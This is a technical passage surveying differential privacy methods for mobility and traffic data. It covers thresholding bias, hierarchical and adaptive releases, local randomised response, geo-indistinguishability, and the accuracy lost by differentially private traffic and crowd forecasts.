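With δ = 10^−8, the threshold is about 39 trips at ε = 1 and 383 at ε = 0.1. This method never adds trips between two places that had none, but if all the flows between two regions are below the threshold, the table shows no travel between them.

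Replacing negative counts with zero has the opposite effect. It removes the errors that were too low and keeps those that were too high. For Laplace noise, the average gain is

bias = (noise scale / 2) × e^(−count / noise scale).

With a noise scale of 10, an empty cell gains five trips on average, a cell with 20 trips gains 0.7, and a cell with 52 gains almost none. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) confirms that this upward bias is at most half the noise scale and is largest for the smallest counts.

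Most cells in a detailed matrix are empty, so an error of half a trip per cell adds up. The Madrid survey matrix in *Towards Standardized Mobility Reports with User-Level Privacy* has at least 1.37 million empty cells. At ε = 1 for each trip, replacing the negative noisy counts with zero would add nearly 700,000 false trips, about three times the real number of trips.

An agency can force the cells to add up to the right total, but any extra trips in some cells must then be subtracted from others. *Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022) describes this effect in US census data, where each state's total is fixed and small counties tended to gain people while large ones tended to lose them. The same adjustment to a trip matrix would make the data show less traffic on busy corridors and more on quiet roads.

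*Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) shows that adjusting cells to match totals causes no bias if negative values are allowed. *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021) proves that some bias is unavoidable if negative values are not allowed. The size of the bias depends on how large the noise is compared with the counts. In 1,000 simulated releases with the noise proposed in *Integer Subspace Differential Privacy*, no county's population fell below zero, so no correction was needed. The bias is a minor concern for large zones, but it can be worse than the noise for a fine and mostly empty matrix. An agency can avoid the bias by publishing the negative counts if it is willing to accept odd-looking figures.

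### Which places get the worst figures

Noise and bias both affect quiet roads and thinly populated areas most. Suppose two rural bus routes carry 20 and 35 people a day. If noise of scale 10 is added to each count, the published figures will rank the routes in the wrong order about one time in five. The same noise would practically never change the order of two city routes with 5,000 and 7,000 passengers.

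Studies of travel data generally find larger errors for smaller areas. Finnegan's *Local Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Frequency Estimation with Application to Mobility Data* (2024) used Irish commuting records to test methods that add noise on each person's device. The best method identified the most common commutes between counties, but the results were much less useful for electoral divisions, which are far smaller. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (2023) examines migration totals from Afghan phone data. In one set of totals, errors were about twice as large for districts as for provinces, but a second set showed no consistent difference.

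These comparisons change the size of all zones at once, so they do not show how much less accurate the figures are for a village than for a city in the same table. Evaluations of mobility methods usually report a single average or maximum for a whole dataset, and a good average can hide unusable rural figures. The arithmetic leaves little doubt that rural figures are less accurate, but few studies have directly measured the gap in transport data.

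### Counting large areas first

Adding up noisy cells can make the totals inaccurate, so an agency can instead count large areas first and then adjust the counts for smaller areas to match those totals. The US Census Bureau developed this top-down approach for the 2020 census, and Boninsegna and Silvestri adapted it to trip data in an algorithm called InfTDA.

One test of the algorithm used the commutes of 28.8 million people in Italy in 2011. Each person reported one regular trip to work or study, so protecting a trip protects everything about that person in the data. The privacy guarantee hides which commute a person made, but the algorithm publishes the exact total number of commuters. Italy's roughly 8,000 municipalities form more than 65 million possible pairs, of which only about 500,000 had any commuters.

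InfTDA starts with the national total and divides it by destination region, then by origin region. It continues with provinces and finally municipalities, making six levels of counts below the total. At each level it does the following:

1. It adds random noise from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to the counts that make up each larger flow.
2. It adjusts them to whole numbers that are not negative and add up to the figure already set for the larger flow. Among the possible adjustments, it picks one that keeps the largest single change as small as possible.
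3. It reduces the smallest counts first, because those are the most likely to be noise in an empty cell.
4. It drops every flow that has reached zero. If no one seems to commute from one province to another, the algorithm never adds noise to the thousands of municipality pairs inside that flow.

InfTDA considerably reduces the error for large areas. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^−8, Gaussian noise added only to municipality pairs would have a standard deviation of about 9 trips. A flow between two of Italy's 20 regions combines around 160,000 such pairs, so its error would typically be about 3,500 trips. InfTDA divides the privacy budget among six levels, which raises the standard deviation to about 21 trips at each level, but it counts regional flows directly, so their errors stay in the tens.

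InfTDA's largest error was about 100 trips at ε = 1 and about 1,000 at ε = 0.1. An error of 100 hardly matters for commuting into Milan, but the average nonzero flow between municipalities was only 58. Most errors are smaller than the maximum, yet at ε = 0.1 a small town could not rely on its own figures. The thresholding method was roughly ten times more accurate for individual municipality pairs but much worse for regions, so the better choice depends on whether planners will combine these counts into regional totals. InfTDA also produced fewer false flows than two other top-down algorithms.

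Most people make more than one distinct trip. If each person contributed ten, InfTDA would need about three times as much noise as if each contributed one, because its Gaussian noise grows with the square root of the number of distinct trips. Laplace noise would have to be ten times as large.

### Fitting the zones to the data

An agency can also avoid tiny counts by using larger zones where there are few trips. For example, it can merge areas until every pair of zones has a minimum number of trips. *Protecting participants or population?* (Armenante, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to do this. Merging alone does not provide differential privacy. *Differentially-Private Publication of Origin-Destination Matrices with Intermediate Stops* (Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi, 2022) combines larger cells with noise.

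They distinguish two kinds of error. Noise error comes from the Laplace noise and increases with the number of cells that a question covers. Uniformity error comes from assuming that trips are spread evenly within a cell, and it increases with the size of the cell. For N points on a map divided into m × m cells, an earlier rule that they build on balances the two errors at

m² = N × ε / 10.

Cells that hold an average of 10/ε points are just large enough to keep the noise, which has a scale of 1/ε, at about a tenth of the average count. With a million points, the grid can then have 100 by 100 cells at ε = 0.1 and 316 by 316 at ε = 1. Collecting ten times as much data allows the same refinement as raising ε tenfold.

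Trips need much coarser cells because each trip has two coordinates for its start, two for its end and two more for every intermediate stop. For 300,000 trips at ε = 0.1, another formula from Shaham and colleagues gives about five intervals for each coordinate, so the cells in a region 70 kilometres wide would be 14 kilometres wide. Recording one intermediate stop would reduce the number of intervals to three and widen the cells to 23 kilometres.

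The density-aware method uses smaller cells where there are more trips. It uses 1% of ε for a noisy count of all trips, which determines how many strips to cut along the first coordinate. It then takes a noisy count of each strip to decide how finely to cut that strip along the next coordinate, so a strip through the city centre gets more cuts than one through farmland. When a noisy count falls below a threshold, the method stops cutting that area and uses the remaining ε to count its trips more accurately. The cuts depend only on noisy counts because boundaries based on the true counts could reveal a trip.

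Shaham and colleagues tested the method on phone data from New York, Denver and Detroit. They sampled 300,000 trajectories in each city and recorded the start and end points on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which gives a matrix with a trillion cells. The guarantee covered one trajectory, with ε between 0.1 and 0.5. On simple maps of phone locations, adding noise to every cell produced about ten times the error of the better methods. For trips, the density-aware method had the lowest average error, and its advantage grew with the number of coordinates. An evenly spaced grid did better on the location maps of New York and Detroit, so using part of ε for adaptive cutting is mainly worthwhile when the data are very sparse. The tests on real trips used only the start and end points. The tests with six coordinates, enough for one intermediate stop, used artificial data.

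For rural areas, this approach gives a less noisy but less detailed figure. A planner gets a usable trip count for a large district but cannot tell which of its villages the trips came from.

*Private Aggregation of Trajectories* (Ghazi, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to routes. The goal is to publish one typical route from many people's tracks while protecting each person's whole track. If the map covers a country, one person could be anywhere in it, and noise large enough to hide their location would obscure the route. But successive points on a track are usually close together, so the algorithm finds a small circle that contains most people's next positions, pulls outliers into it and adds noise in proportion to the circle's size. It then moves the circle along the route. This works with hundreds of tracks, whereas earlier methods based on synthetic trajectories needed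 millions.

### Adding noise to patterns instead of cells

Neighbouring places often have similar traffic, and a busy area this month will probably be busy next month. Methods that treat each cell separately don't use this information. PrivSTD (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a method designed for detailed maps of where people are, adds the noise to patterns that extend across the whole map.

PrivSTD first counts the location reports in each grid cell and time slice. It then uses a discrete cosine transform, the technique behind JPEG images, to rewrite each map of counts as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe broad features such as a dense centre and emptier suburbs, and fast waves describe differences between adjacent cells. PrivSTD adds Gaussian noise to the strength of every wave. The transform requires no extra noise, because the total change one location report makes to the strengths is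 no larger than the change it makes to the cell counts.

PrivSTD gains accuracy by discarding waves. For each wave, it adds up the squared noisy strengths over all time slices and checks whether noise alone could plausibly explain the total. It keeps a block of slow waves that includes all those with a clear signal, and sets the rest to zero. Keeping 40 by 40 waves out of 384 by 384, for example, would leave only about 1% of the noise energy and reduce the typical error from noise in a cell to about a tenth. It then turns the waves back into a map and cleans the map further with a neural network trained only on the noisy output. These later steps use no additional ε.

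Ye and colleagues first protected single location reports in three datasets: check-ins from the Foursquare app in Tokyo, taxi positions in San Francisco, and check-ins from the Gowalla app in San Francisco. The table gives the average relative error of a cell at ε = 1. VDR is an earlier method that also uses a neural network but adds noise to cells.

| Method | Foursquare, Tokyo | Taxis, San Francisco | Gowalla, San Francisco |
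|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 49% | 47% | 65% |
| VDR | 15% | 19% | 17% |
| PrivSTD | 12% | 15% | 13% |

The improvement is large over a uniform grid but modest over VDR. When the true count is very small, the formula for relative error divides by a minimum value instead, so these percentages understate the relative errors in the quietest cells. Protecting only a single report gives users weak protection, since the Tokyo dataset has about 94 reports per user.

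In a second set of tests, Ye and colleagues protected all of a person's data at ε = 3, on a grid of 384 by 384 cells. They tried caps of 3 to 21 reports per person. PrivSTD's error was 41–42% for check-ins in Tokyo, 36–39% in Stockholm and 55–66% in Austin. In Tokyo, four older methods had errors of 47–50% at every cap, so little of PrivSTD's advantage remained. Even with a cap of 21, at most a third of the Tokyo check-ins could be used.

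Discarding fast waves also smooths away sharp local peaks. With a cap of three reports in Stockholm, PrivSTD was more than four times worse than VDR at locating the nearest busy spot. When Ye and colleagues made the grid finer, errors in cell counts often fell at first, because smaller cells describe the city better, then rose as noise became the main source of error.

### Counts that update all day

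Live traffic services need detail in both place and time. The zone pair with 5,000 daily trips averages about 17 trips per five-minute period, so noise of scale 10 gives an average error of 58%.

Maps of the vehicles currently on the road are even harder to protect, because the same trip appears in several updates. A vehicle that drives for 40 minutes appears in about eight successive five-minute maps, so hiding the whole trip at ε = 1 takes eight times the noise that a single map would need. If the guarantee covers only a sliding window of updates, the noise grows with the length of the window. Du and colleagues give the example of 100 drivers, of whom 98 need protection over any four updates and two need it over any eight. With ε = 1 split equally among the updates, the average squared error is 32 for a window of four and 128 for a window of eight. Giving everyone the longer window therefore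 doubles the typical error, even though only two drivers need it.

The standard way to publish running totals privately is to use a tree of noisy counts, which gives more accurate totals than simpler methods. Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor, Toniann Pitassi and Guy Rothblum studied this problem of continually updated private counts in 2010. Suppose a bridge operator publishes the number of crossings so far that day every five minutes. If it adds new noise to each total, a crossing just after midnight affects all 288 totals that day, so each one needs noise of scale 288/ε. The operator could instead add noise once to each five-minute count and sum the noisy counts, but the errors would build up through the day.

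With the tree method, the operator makes noisy counts for blocks of one period, two periods, four, eight and so on. The total after seven periods is the sum of a block of four, a block of two and a block of one. A day requires nine block sizes. Each crossing falls into one block of each size, so every block gets noise of scale 9/ε. Any total during the day is the sum of at most eight blocks. The table compares the standard deviation of the least accurate total when ε = 1 protects a single crossing.

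| Length of the series | New noise on every total | Sum of noisy five-minute counts | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day (288 updates) | 407 | 24 | 36 |
| One week (2,016 updates) | 2,851 | 63 | 49 |
| One year (105,120 updates) | 148,662 | 459 | 96 |

Over a single day, the tree is less accurate than summing the noisy counts. Over a year, the tree's error is about a fifth of the sum's, because the tree's error grows only slightly faster than the number of block sizes. However, the tree makes the latest five-minute count less accurate, with noise of scale 9 in a one-day tree, compared with 1 if the operator published the count directly. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), which deals with advertising data, notes that existing methods for private streams focus mainly on running totals. These methods suit a road authority that reports traffic over months better than a navigation app that needs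 to know how many cars are on the bridge now.

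## What does it cost to add the noise on the phone or in the vehicle?

A road authority that publishes noisy counts still keeps the exact records. Its privacy guarantee holds against people who read the published table, but not against its own staff or a hacker who copies its database. Local differential privacy protects against them too, because each phone or vehicle randomises its data before sending it. But since every device adds its own noise, the combined error is much larger than if a trusted holder had added noise once to the total.

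### Reasons not to trust the collector

*Towards Mobility Data Science* says the choice between local and central noise depends on whether people trust the service provider. Santos, Cunha and Vilela give two examples of why they might not in *Location Privacy Protection through Road Network Adaptability and User Mobility Prediction*. In November 2022, 40 US state attorneys general announced a $391.5 million settlement with Google over allegedly misleading location controls. Users who had switched off Location History could believe that tracking had stopped, although Google could still collect their locations through another setting. In the second example, investigators found that Wi-Fi connection data had helped to track participants in a May 2024 sit-in at the University of Melbourne.

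Central noise would not have helped in either case, because the holder had the exact records. Distrust also limits the data available for training. Cunningham, Cormode and colleagues point out in *Real-World Trajectory Sharing with Local Differential Privacy* that public concern has restricted the sharing of trajectories, even for contact tracing and for fitting public services to travel patterns.

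### Randomised response with 10,000 phones

The simplest local method is randomised response, the technique behind the coin-toss survey about drug use. For a yes-or-no question, a phone sends the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, it sends the truth 73% of the time.

Suppose a city asks 10,000 phones whether they crossed a certain bridge this morning, and 1,200 of them did. Each phone that crossed has a 73.1% chance of sending a yes, and each phone that didn't has a 26.9% chance. On average, the city receives 877 true yeses and 2,367 false ones, or 3,244 in total. If no phone had crossed, it would expect 2,689 false yeses. It subtracts these and divides the remaining 555 by 0.462, the difference between the two chances, to get 1,200.

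In practice, chance moves the number of yeses up or down by about 44, and dividing by 0.462 turns this into an error of about 96 crossings. For n phones, the standard deviation of the estimate is

local error = √n × e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1).

Central Laplace noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which does not depend on n. The table compares the two at ε = 1 when 12% of the phones crossed the bridge.

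| Phones | True crossings | Local error | Central error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 9.6 (80%) | 1.4 (12%) |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 96 (8%) | 1.4 (0.1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 120,000 | 960 (0.8%) | 1.4 (0.001%) |

A large population therefore makes local noise tolerable for a busy bridge, but not for a quiet road. If 500 of the million phones used a country lane, the error is still about 960, because the 999,500 phones elsewhere also send random answers. A higher ε reduces the error, but 10,000 phones would need an ε of about 8.5 to match the central error at ε = 1. At that ε, an attacker who started at even odds could become 99.98% certain of a phone's true answer.

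The Living Library's *What privacy preserving techniques make possible* recommends randomised response to transport authorities, and presents the yes-or-no format as an advantage because it makes them ask for only what they need. The format suits a single question, such as whether someone crossed a particular bridge, but an origin-destination matrix needs a question for every pair of zones. In a city with 500 zones, each phone would have to send 250,000 randomised answers. Changing one trip to another changes two of the true answers, so each answer gets half of ε. If a million phones each report one trip at ε = 1, the noise in every cell has a standard deviation of about 2,000 trips, while the average cell contains four. The largest errors in the matrix would be close to 9,000 trips, so only the busiest corridors would stand out.

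### Local noise, central noise and k-anonymity compared

In *Impact of federated data with local differential privacy for human mobility modeling*, Gibbs, Musolesi and colleagues (2026) compared local noise with central differential privacy and k-anonymity, two methods that rely on a trusted data holder. They simulated US phone data from real travel patterns, built networks of movement between places and measured how accurate each network remained under each method. Armenante and colleagues define k-anonymity for an origin-destination matrix as requiring at least k trips for each origin-destination pair that appears in the table.

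Gibbs and colleagues found that the noise needed to protect each individual limits the usefulness of locally protected data. They also varied the privacy settings and the size of the areas and time periods, and concluded that the choice of geographic units is key to whether the data are useful. Neither k-anonymity nor small-count suppression has an ε, so a k-anonymous network that is more accurate than a noisy one may provide weaker protection.

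In the example of the million phones, suppose the city merges its 500 zones into 20 districts, so that the average pair of districts has 2,500 trips. If the phones report districts from the start, the error in each pair is still about 2,000 trips, or 80% of the average count. If they report the original zones and the city adds up the noisy cells afterwards, each pair of districts combines 625 cells, and the error grows to about 50,000 trips. A trusted holder can recount the exact records with different zones, if its privacy budget allows, but a collector that uses local noise has no exact records, so it has to choose suitable zones before it collects anything.

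Combining data over a longer period reduces the relative error only if people accept a weaker privacy guarantee. Adding seven daily matrices multiplies the trips by seven but the error by only 2.6, so the 80% error falls to about 30%. Each person's reports then add up to ε = 7 for the week. If the city keeps the weekly total at ε = 1 by giving each day ε = 1/7, the error for the week is about 37,000 trips on an average of 17,500, which is a larger relative error than the 80% for a single day at ε = 1.

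A compromise is to hide individual data from the collector but add the noise centrally. *Releasing Large-Scale Human Mobility Histograms with Differential Privacy* (2024) describes such a system, which protects everything a user contributes in a week. Each device scales down its data according to the modes of transport its owner used, which limits how much one person can add. A secure aggregation protocol combines the contributions before they reach the analysts. The server rescales the totals, adds noise once and discards results that are too noisy. The error is therefore close to that of a system that collects individual data and adds noise to the totals, but users must trust that the server adds the noise and that the protocol keeps their contributions hidden.

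### Moving the location instead of changing the answer

Navigation apps need a location rather than a yes or no. Ordinary local differential privacy would require a phone in the city centre to send almost the same distribution of reports as a phone 50 kilometres away, and those reports would be nearly useless for finding a route. Geo-indistinguishability relaxes the requirement for places that are far apart. Liu, Wang and Xu (2021), in *Privacy-preserving Travel Time Prediction with Uncertainty Using GPS Trace Data*, state it for any two true locations P and P′ that are a distance d apart, and any reported location P*:

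Pr[report P* from P] ≤ e^(ε × d) × Pr[report P* from P′].

The usual way to satisfy this is to add planar Laplace noise. The phone picks a random direction, draws a distance from a gamma distribution with an average of 2/ε, and reports the point that far from its true position in that direction. Here ε has a unit, such as "per metre", so it can't be compared with the ε used for a count.

| ε per metre | Average displacement | 95% of displacements are below | Most that a report can change the odds between two places 100 m apart |
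|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 m | 4,744 m | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 | 200 m | 474 m | 2.7 times |
| 0.1 | 20 m | 47 m | 22,000 times |

With ε at 0.01 per metre, a report reveals little about which building someone is in but a lot about which part of the city. For two places ten kilometres apart, the exponent ε × d is 100, so the guarantee no longer prevents someone from telling which is the true location.

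Small values of ε quickly become impractical. Liu and colleagues give the example of a man in Times Square who wants a list of nearby restaurants and sets ε to 0.1 per mile. The location he reports can change an observer's odds between two places a mile apart by a factor of at most 1.1, which is strong protection. But this setting shifts his location by 20 miles on average, so he could easily get a list of restaurants in a New Jersey suburb.

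### Fitting displaced points to roads

Traffic models need data on which road a vehicle was on, so engineers use map matching, which fits a series of GPS points to a plausible route through the road network. Map matching works despite ordinary GPS errors of a few metres, but moving a point 200 metres can put it several streets away, in a river or on the opposite side of a motorway. In *Differential Privacy in Aggregated Mobility Networks*, Haydari, Chuah and colleagues (2021) warn that moving a point by a few blocks can change the matched route dramatically because of one-way streets and the positions of motorway exits.

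The noise also makes speed estimates less accurate. Suppose a car drives along a straight road at 30 km/h and reports its position once a minute, with noise of 0.01 per metre. It covers 500 metres between reports, but the noise in the two positions gives the measured distance a standard deviation of 245 metres, so the estimated speed is typically wrong by about 15 km/h. If the car reports every ten seconds, it covers only 83 metres between reports and appears to drive backwards about a third of the time. Averaging over many cars reduces these errors on a busy road if the points can still be matched to it. On a quiet road there may be too few cars, and points displaced from busier roads nearby can outnumber the points from cars that were actually on it.

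### Repeated reports from one vehicle

The displacements in the table are for a single report. A car that spends every night outside the same house and sends a new noisy position each time gradually reveals the address, because the errors point in random directions and tend to cancel when the reports are averaged. At 0.01 per metre, the average of 30 reports is typically about 40 metres from the house, and the average of 100 reports about 22 metres.

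Randomised response has the same weakness. If a phone answers the question about the bridge every morning at ε = 1, and its owner has a fixed routine, the more frequent answer after a month is the true one more than 99% of the time.

A phone can protect a fixed place by choosing one noisy location for it and sending that location every time. This doesn't work for a moving vehicle, because each position is new. Santos and colleagues note that repeated reports can quickly use up the privacy budget. A trip with 30 reports, each with an ε of 0.01 per metre, has a total ε of 0.3 per metre, which gives the same formal protection as a single report displaced by an average of 7 metres. To keep the total ε at 0.01 per metre for the whole trip, the vehicle would have to displace each report by an average of 6 kilometres.

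### Predicting travel times from noisy traces

Liu and colleagues designed a way to estimate travel times without collecting exact traces. They aimed to estimate the whole distribution of times for a route, so that a navigation app could show a driver, for example, that there is a 90% chance of arriving within ten minutes.

One method fixes a total ε for each trip and limits the number of positions a phone sends, since fewer reports mean less noise in each. The phone adds planar Laplace noise to each position before sending it. With a total ε of 0.01 per metre, the noise moves each position by an average of one kilometre if the phone sends five reports, and four kilometres if it sends 20. The service provider then matches the noisy positions to the route it wants to study.

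The provider then discards unusable trajectories, keeping only those with at least two consecutive positions that match the route and no net backward movement between such positions. It can also give more weight to trajectories that contribute more to the estimate. These steps use only noisy positions and public maps, so they do not weaken the privacy guarantee.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the predictions were satisfactorily accurate with a reasonably small loss of privacy. But their filter could introduce a bias, because it removes trips that appear to run backward due to the noise but keeps trips that the noise makes too long. Unless the provider corrects for this, the remaining cars will tend to look faster than they were, and the predicted travel times will be too short. Because it discards trips, the method also needs more drivers than one based on exact traces, which is a particular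 problem on quiet routes.

### Noise that takes account of roads

Adding noise only where a trip is most sensitive preserves more of the route. Haydari and colleagues move each trip's origin and destination, which are often a home or a workplace, before matching the trip to roads and combining all trips into one network. Their method adapts the noise to the density and type of nearby roads, because an amount that is enough in a dense city centre may be too little in a thinly populated area. To choose the amount privately, they use the sparse vector technique, which compares values in turn with a noisy threshold and reports the first one that exceeds it.

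The total length of the resulting road network differed from the original by at most 9%. This is a small error for identifying main routes or studying congestion across a district, the uses Haydari and colleagues have in mind. But total length can hide errors, because a road missing in one place can offset a false one elsewhere. The method also starts from raw GPS data, so people must still trust the data holder, and Haydari and colleagues left tests against practical attacks for later research. Several of them released the method as open-source software in 2025.

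A vehicle that adds noise to its own location can still report a place where a vehicle could be. The Graph-Exponential Mechanism measures distance along the shortest route and always reports a point on the road network. This avoids off-road points, which make services less accurate and may help attackers. Santos and colleagues build on this method with a neural network that predicts a vehicle's next five locations, and they use its predictions in two ways.

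The first method adjusts ε to how predictable the next location is. The network makes each prediction 50 times with random variations, and the spread of the results gives a predictability score p between 0 and 1. The vehicle then uses

ε = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) × e^(−2p).

A predictable commute gets more noise than an unusual detour because an attacker could guess the commute more easily. Some drivers may need the opposite, since an unusual trip to a clinic can be more sensitive than the daily drive to work.

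In the second method, if the five predicted locations are close together, the vehicle adds noise to their central point once and reports the result five times. This uses the ε of one report instead of five. A traffic model then receives one approximate position for a slow-moving car, which is enough to show that the area is busy but not how fast the queue is moving. Santos and colleagues found that using predictions improved the balance between privacy and accuracy and made the reports more resistant to attacks that predict locations.

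Chen, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Context-Aware Metric Differential Privacy for Vehicle Trajectory Data*, take a vehicle's earlier locations into account. They observe that the same displacement can matter a little or a lot, depending on the direction of travel. Reporting a car slightly south-west of its true position may barely change the estimated distance to a petrol station if the car is heading south-west, but could imply a very different drive if it is heading north-east.

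One method calculates the probability of reporting each possible location, given the vehicle's true location and recent history. It chooses the probabilities that minimise the average error in estimated travel cost while satisfying the privacy limits. In tests with taxi data, it reduced this error by at least 15.6% in Rome and 4.9% in Porto compared with existing methods.

Part of that gain may come from a looser guarantee. Chen and colleagues measure the distance between two possibilities by their current locations plus a weighted difference between their histories. Two cars at neighbouring addresses that arrived by different routes therefore count as further apart than under ordinary geo-indistinguishability, so a report may reveal more about which car sent it. Even if the guarantees were equivalent, a 5–16% reduction would be small next to the gap between local and central noise, which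 is a factor of about 70 for a simple count of 10,000 phones at ε = 1.

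## How much accuracy do traffic and crowd forecasts lose?

Noise matters only if it is large compared with the errors a forecaster makes even when trained on exact data. Noise of 160 people in the data barely affects a forecast that is typically wrong by 1,200 people, but noise of the same size ruins one that is typically wrong by 20 vehicles. Measured accuracy losses range from less than 1% for crowds in large parts of Paris to more than 50% for some models that forecast traffic at single road sensors.

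### Noise in the data or in the training steps

An engineer can add noise at two points when training a forecaster. The simpler method is input perturbation, which adds noise to the counts before training. Post-processing doesn't weaken differential privacy, so the trained model has the same guarantee as the noisy counts. The data holder can also publish those counts.

The other method, DP-SGD, trains on the true counts but limits what the model can learn from any one example. A neural network has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and compares the network's forecasts with what happened. For each example, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the error. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters slightly.

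Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*, adapt DP-SGD to forecasts for road sensors. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of examples. One example might be four days of readings from a sensor, followed by the day that the model has to forecast.
2. Calculate the gradient for each example separately.
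3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C, so that a day with a road closure cannot change the model more than any other day could.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every number in the sum, and divide by the batch size.
5. Use the result to adjust the parameters.
6. Add the privacy loss from this step to a running total, and stop training when the total reaches the chosen ε.

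Drawing the batches at random uses less of the privacy budget, because each step reveals nothing about the examples outside its batch, and an outsider doesn't know which examples the batch contained.

The noise in a single step can be larger than the useful signal. With a batch of 256 examples and σ = 4, the settings that Schuchardt and colleagues used for traffic, the noise in each parameter's average gradient is C × 4/256, or C/64. In a network with 10,000 parameters, these errors have a combined length of about 1.6 × C, while the average of the clipped gradients can be no longer than C. Training still works because the random errors tend to cancel over thousands of steps while the useful changes add up, but every extra step uses more of the privacy budget.

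DP-SGD protects the training data from people who can see the finished model, but not from someone who copies the exact counts, which the data holder keeps. The guarantee also doesn't cover new counts that the model uses later. A 9:00 forecast that depends on the true count at 8:30 may reveal something about who was there at 8:30. With input perturbation, the holder can add noise to the new counts as well.

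### Crowds in six regions of Paris

*Differentially Private Multivariate Time Series Forecasting of Aggregated Human Mobility* (Arcolezi, Couchot and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of the two methods. It used 72 days of data from August to November 2020, in which the phone operator Orange counted the people in each of six regions of Paris every 30 minutes. The study trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a series of readings in order, on the first 65 days and tested it on the last seven. The network used the previous three hours of counts, the time of day and the day of the week to predict the next count in every region.

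The study measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. Averaged over the six regions, repeating the last count gave an error of 1,504 people. The network reduced this to 1,214 without privacy. With privacy, at values of ε between 0.0317 and 0.065 for each half-hour, its error was 1,221 to 1,248, an increase of 0.57% to 2.8%. DP-SGD was slightly more accurate than input perturbation at all four values of ε tested. The choice of network affected accuracy more than the noise did, since an LSTM, another common type, had an error of 1,254 without privacy.

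These values of ε are very small, so the low loss looks surprising at first. For input perturbation, Arcolezi and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of

σ = sensitivity × √(2 × ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With δ = 10^−7, the square root is 5.72. They don't state the sensitivity, but it is 1 if each person counts in only one region per half-hour. The noise then has a standard deviation of 160 people at ε = 0.0357. Independent errors combine as squares, so adding noise of 160 to a forecast error of 1,214 gives

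√(1,214² + 160²) = 1,224,

an increase of less than 1%. The measured increase at this ε was 1.5%.

Accuracy losses are larger than average in the smaller regions. The table shows results for input perturbation at ε = 0.0317, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 180 people if the sensitivity is 1.

| Region | Average number of people | Noise as a share of the average | Error without privacy | Error with privacy | Increase |
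|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 116,777 | 0.2% | 2,560 | 2,562 | 0.1% |
| R2 | 14,307 | 1.3% | 968 | 1,012 | 4.5% |
| R3 | 16,274 | 1.1% | 1,283 | 1,351 | 5.3% |
| R4 | 11,758 | 1.5% | 832 | 863 | 3.7% |
| R5 | 4,166 | 4.3% | 479 | 534 | 11.4% |
| R6 | 11,559 | 1.6% | 1,164 | 1,169 | 0.4% |

In the smallest region, repeating the last count gave an error of 561, so noise removed about two thirds of the network's advantage over that rule. The largest region lost almost no accuracy, and it dominates the average because its errors are so large in absolute terms.

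Differences of one or two percent in this study may be due to chance. Arcolezi and colleagues reported the best of ten training runs for each model, and the average error was slightly larger at ε = 0.065 than at the stricter ε = 0.0399. The pattern is clearer in the smallest region, where accuracy loss under input perturbation rose steadily from 1% to 11% as ε fell.

Losses would be much larger for a street that carries 400 vehicles in half an hour, where noise of 160 is 40% of the count.

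### What 65 days reveal about one phone user

Each ε value in the Paris study covers a single half-hour, but many people are in the city all day, every day. Arcolezi and colleagues calculated a worst case for someone who appears in all 3,120 training intervals. Simple composition gives a total ε between 99 and 203, which is too high to guarantee meaningful protection.

For input perturbation, this total greatly overstates the privacy loss. With Gaussian noise, the loss depends on the square root of the sum of the squared changes that one person makes to the counts. Someone who adds one to 3,120 counts makes a combined change of √3,120, or about 56. Publishing all 65 days therefore reveals as much about that person as publishing a single count that they change by 56, with noise of 160. The exact Gaussian formula gives a total ε of about 1.7 at δ = 10^−7. Across the four settings in the study,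 the total is between 1.5 and 3.2. Arcolezi and colleagues left tighter calculations of this kind outside the scope of their paper.

This result assumes a sensitivity of 1. If a phone could be counted in all six regions in the same half-hour and the noise were not adjusted for that, the total would be about 4.5 instead of 1.7. The total also grows as the operator publishes more data, reaching about 4.3 after a year. Even so, for regions with thousands of people, input perturbation can keep forecasts accurate while giving each person a meaningful privacy guarantee over two months.

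The calculation doesn't apply to DP-SGD. Each training example contains six past counts and the count to be predicted, so one half-hour appears in up to seven examples. Someone who is always in the city appears in every example and can affect every gradient. Clipping each example's gradient separately therefore does much less to limit that person's total influence.

### Forecasts for single road sensors

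Schuchardt and colleagues point out that earlier forecasting studies, including the one by Arcolezi and colleagues, applied the standard DP-SGD guarantee without allowing for the overlap between windows of readings. Treating each window as a separate example underestimates the privacy loss for one reading, while assuming that every window contains the reading overestimates it.

Schuchardt and colleagues calculated how likely a reading is to be used in a training step. Their method picks sensors at random, then a random window from each sensor's history. The traffic data contain about two years of hourly readings from 862 road sensors in California, so a batch of 256 windows, one from each chosen sensor, uses about 30% of the sensors. For models that use 96 hours of history to predict the next 24, a window has about a 0.7% chance of including any given hour. A reading therefore has about a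 0.2% chance of being used in any one step. They also proved that taking only one window from each chosen sensor minimises the privacy loss per pass through the data.

They trained four kinds of neural network and scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a range of predicted values with what happened. When a forecast is a single number, their version of the score equals the total absolute error divided by the total of the true values. Lower scores are better. A forecast that repeated the reading from the same hour of the previous day scored 0.251.

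DeepAR, the best network, had an error of 0.124 without differential privacy. Its error was 17% higher (0.145) at ε = 1 and 27% higher (0.157) at ε = 0.5. The other three networks' errors rose by 46% to 56% at ε = 0.5, but all three were still more accurate than a forecast that reused the previous day's readings.

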